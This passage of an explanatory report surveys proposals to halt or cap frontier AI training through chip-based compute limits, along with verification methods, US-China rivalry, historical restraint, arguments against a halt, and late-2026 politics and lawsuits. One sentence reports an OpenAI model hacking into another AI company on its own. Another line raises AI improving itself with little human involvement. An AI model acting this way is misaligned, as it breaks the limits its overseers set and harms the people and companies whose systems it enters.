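- **Location.** A station sends the chip a message and times the signed reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away.
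- **Connections.** A chip works only with other chips on an approved list, which limits the size of the group.
- **Licences.** A chip does a fixed amount of work and then stops until the regulator renews its permission.

Aguirre expects the caps to prevent AI from improving itself into superintelligence, but not to prevent every dangerous system. He would therefore add licensing and strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm even if it was not careless. The strictest rules would apply to systems that are highly capable, general and able to act on their own.

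### Belfield's institutions modelled on nuclear governance

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, examined four institutions, mostly borrowed from the control of nuclear technology. He wanted to govern frontier AI rather than stop it.

1. National regulators would examine any training run above 10^26 operations, and might eventually have to approve it in advance.
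2. An international AI agency would check that national rules were working, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks nuclear sites.
3. A Secure Chips Agreement would let countries import the most advanced chips only if they met the agency's standards. Belfield modelled it on the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).
4. The United States, its allies and private companies would carry out frontier training runs together.

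The fourth institution would continue frontier development, so the package as a whole is not a halt. But governments could use the first three to enforce one. Regulators would refuse permission for larger training runs, and a country that allowed them anyway would lose its supply of chips.

| Proposal | What it limits | Threshold | Who verifies | Countries that must join |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Training, large groups of chips and some AI research | Ban above 10^24 operations, monitoring from 10^22 | An international technical body, with American and Chinese intelligence services | The United States and China first, then as many others as possible |
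| Aguirre | Total computation and running speed | 10^27 operations, and 10^20 a second | National regulators, with the help of a few chip companies | At least the United States and China |
| Belfield | Unapproved training and access to advanced chips | Scrutiny above 10^26 operations, rising over time | National regulators and an international agency | The United States and its allies first, then countries that want chips |

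### Why chips are easier to count than knowledge

All three proposals depend on hardware. Aguirre points out that anyone can copy software at almost no cost, send it across a border and change it instantly, but nobody can do that with a chip. Chip production is also more concentrated than the nuclear industry. Belfield found that each item on the international control list for nuclear goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. Large groups of chips also need a lot of electricity and cooling, which are hard to hide.

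Education and knowledge are much harder to control than chips. A government can't tell which mathematics graduates will work for a bank, a hospital or an AI company, and it can't confiscate what they know. Limiting the number of graduates would affect millions of people to reach the few thousand who build frontier models. Chip inspectors can concentrate on a product that has few other uses.

They would still have to find the chips already sold. Scher and colleagues suggest combining sales records, compulsory reports, electricity use, intelligence, surprise inspections and tips from employees. Inspectors would then have to work out whether the chips were training new models or running old ones, which at first would require constant physical access. Belfield describes another method, in which an auditor sends a mathematical puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip busy with undeclared work fails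 to answer in time.

Even a very accurate count of chips might not be enough to enforce MIRI's limit. If inspectors tracked 99.9 percent of the 23 million H100-equivalents that Nvidia will make in 2026, 23,000 would still be missing. Running together, those chips could reach MIRI's limit of 10^24 operations in about a day, but they would need nearly three years to reach Aguirre's cap of 10^27. A higher limit is therefore much easier to enforce, but it allows more powerful models.

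A low limit would also constrain many more countries. Renting enough H100s to reach MIRI's limit of 10^24 operations would cost between $1 million and $2 million, at $2 to $3 an hour for each chip. The 140 or so H100s that the University of Cape Town could buy with its grant would reach it in less than six months. South Korea's A.X K1 probably took four or five times the permitted amount. Dozens of countries could afford to break the limit, so enforcement would depend on the small number of chipmakers rather than the small number of frontier developers.

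### Technologies that governments gave up

In *Paths Untaken* (2022), Matthijs Maas, who studies AI law and policy, argued that people have held back from more technologies than most of us realise. For example, President John F. Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today.

Maas thinks such cases are undercounted. An abandoned project leaves fewer traces than a finished weapon, and governments often keep those traces secret. Sweden worked towards a nuclear bomb until the 1960s, but the public only learned in 1985 how far it had got. People also tend to decide afterwards that whatever they gave up was useless or would never have worked, so giving it up no longer looks like restraint. Overcounting is also a risk, because some abandoned technologies really were useless.

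Jeffrey Heninger, who wrote the AI Impacts essay on earlier pauses, argues that a long halt to AI would not require a totalitarian world government. His example is nuclear power, where American regulators approved no new reactors between 1978 and 2012. But France built dozens of reactors during those years, so the example is better evidence that one country can stop an industry than that the whole world can.

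The history of biological weapons shows the danger of relying on promises. The United States gave them up in 1969, and most countries joined a treaty banning them in the 1970s, but the treaty had no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. A data centre full of AI chips is easier to recognise than a biological weapons laboratory, which can look much like one that makes vaccines.

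AI may be harder to give up than any of these technologies. Companies are investing almost $1 trillion a year in it, more than a billion people use it, and armed forces want it for intelligence, cyberattacks and weapons. People associated nuclear power with the bomb from the start, while most know AI as a helpful chatbot. *If Anyone Builds It* concedes this difference but argues that people would accept a ban if they understood the danger. Aguirre says that the technologies great powers have refrained from developing are mostly ones they did not want, such as armies of cloned soldiers, and that others have rarely stopped them from developing something they wanted badly.

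### Rivalry between the United States and China

The United States and China may each refuse to stop for fear that the other will continue in secret. The Trump administration has avoided large-scale AI regulation partly because regulation might help China, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The United States would also give up its lead by stopping. Scher and colleagues acknowledge both problems and write that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt.

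They reply that nobody wins a race to build something that kills everyone, and that inspections and intelligence can deal with the fear of cheating. This is persuasive if both governments believe they could not control superintelligence. A government that thinks it could probably control superintelligence would see a lead as extremely valuable, and better inspections would not change its mind.

The agreement could also end quickly. Under MIRI's draft, most of the chips would remain in working data centres. A government that expelled the inspectors could start a forbidden training run the same day, and Colossus 2 would pass 10^24 operations in less than half an hour. Training a model beyond the frontier would take longer, perhaps weeks or months. Scher and colleagues considered having members shut down the chips and the factories that make them, which might give other countries ten years or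 more to respond. They decided against it because people would lose the AI they already use.

### Falling costs and limits on research

Algorithmic progress would gradually undermine any fixed ceiling on training. Scher and colleagues use a rate of threefold a year, at which a model that takes 10^27 operations today would fit under MIRI's ceiling in a little over six years. More countries could then build it, and eventually people could build it on ordinary computers. Aguirre accepts that his caps would become harder to maintain and might have to fall.

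MIRI's draft would also restrict research on more efficient AI chips, training spread over many locations, and methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. Inspectors would interview researchers, protect informants and check that permitted training runs used only approved methods. Scher and colleagues think this is practical because so few people have the relevant skills, and they point to the secrecy the United States has imposed on nuclear weapons research since 1946.

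Scher and colleagues say they dislike restricting research and would do it only because compute limits alone would not last. The line between restricted and permitted research would be hard to draw, because a cheaper way to train a general-purpose model could also help someone train a medical one. Researchers could work on ideas privately, as programmers did with encryption. But they would struggle to test those ideas without large amounts of compute, so research would slow even if some people broke the rules.

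AI systems that do research are a more serious problem. MIRI's 2025 draft limits training but lets people keep running existing models. Scher and colleagues warned that if AI could do much of the work of developing AI, governments would need more intrusive controls on how people run these models. METR's estimate that AI has already sped up progress at Anthropic suggests that this point is close, so the draft may already be too permissive.

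### Power of the enforcing states

MIRI's draft would give two governments great power over everyone else. The United States and China could change the rules without any other country's vote, decide who may own a modest data centre, attack facilities they considered dangerous, and would watch individual researchers. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse these powers, but argue that the present course is worse, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence might leave between one and ten people in charge of the most powerful technology in history. They suggest narrow legal powers, openness and joint control by several countries as safeguards.

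The choice looks different for India or France. Under the NPT, five countries kept their nuclear weapons while promising to work towards disarmament, and they still have them. MIRI's draft is fairer than the NPT in one respect, since American and Chinese developers would have to stop too. But the United States would keep most of the world's AI chips and many of the best existing models, so the agreement would preserve its advantage. Belfield's plan is closer to the NPT, because other countries would accept inspections in return for chips while the United States and its allies went on building frontier AI.

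### The case against any halt

Some people oppose every kind of halt because they think AI will do far more good than harm. Marc Andreessen, an investor in AI companies, argued in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) that AI will speed up science and medicine, raise wages and give every child a tutor. He dismissed the fear that AI might decide to kill people, saying that it is a program and has no desires. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) he wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives".

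A halt could lead to more deaths. About 62 million people die each year. If better AI would have prevented a tenth of those deaths, a ten-year halt would lead to 62 million additional deaths, or about 0.75 percent of the world's population. Counting only people alive today, the halt would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. If AI would have prevented half of all deaths, the threshold would be nearly 4 points. Many AI researchers put the risk of extinction higher than that, but nobody knows how much a ten-year halt would reduce it.

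Andreessen's argument about desires is weak, because a program can do harm without having any. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports that an OpenAI model hacked into another AI company on its own in July. Andreessen's argument about benefits is better. *If Anyone Builds It* answers that nobody can enjoy the benefits of a superintelligence that kills everyone, and that a ban could make exceptions for medical AI. Narrow medical systems might provide part of the benefit, but no one can say how much would depend on more capable general models.

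### Where politics stands in December 2026

No government has agreed to limit the size of training runs by treaty. The most ambitious official plan is Britain's. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement, and called for a "Manchester Compact" when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), it would have four parts:

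- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves science and medicine and stays out of the hands of criminals and other bad actors.

Britain's AI Security Institute had warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Even so, none of the plan's four parts caps training or requires anyone to count chips. Burnham wants the international agreement before a British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Chatham House's *How the UK should push for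 safer AI* (2026) stresses that the plan needs the United States and China.

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI. In September they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (ABC News, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). In November Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that people should stay involved in major military decisions, though neither side explained how (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Regular contact between officials is an early step in MIRI's plan, and limits on training come several steps later. Meanwhile, the United States is tightening its chip controls on China.

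Some Americans are trying to stop frontier AI through the courts. On 12 November, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking a judge to bar them from developing or releasing new models. The nonprofits argue that the companies are breaking California's law against unfair competition by endangering the public, and they quote the companies' leaders on the danger. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, for example, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four.

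The defendants were the five developers with the most compute at the end of 2025, so a broad order would stop most frontier AI development in the United States. It would not bind Chinese companies, which Scher and colleagues estimate might catch up in about six months. The nonprofits would also have to persuade a state court to use consumer and business law to order a halt that Congress has not imposed. Swenson says Congress may act after the Democrats' victory in the November elections.

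State governments have brought similar cases. In September Florida asked a judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and the judge has not yet ruled, according to Claims Journal. OpenAI then said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. In October eight other states sued to stop OpenAI from building self-improving AI unless it can ensure that the AI shares human values.

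### General and targeted limits compared

The table assumes a general limit deep enough to threaten advanced chipmaking and a targeted limit similar to MIRI's draft.

| | General limit | Targeted limit |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on frontier AI | Probably a long delay; a permanent stop only if people never rebuild | Stops large training runs soon after it takes effect, but better methods weaken it |
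| Countries needed | Nearly all, including the United States and China | The United States and China first, then chipmaking countries and others with many AI chips |
| Enforcement | Inspectors and penalties weaken as every economy shrinks | Inspectors count chips and check their use, backed by states that remain rich |
| Human cost | Extreme poverty for billions of people, and many deaths | Losses for AI companies and investors, a possible recession, and the benefits that better AI would have brought |
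| Durability | Could last for generations, though people would have strong reasons to rebuild | Lasts while the United States and China agree, and could fail within months if either leaves |
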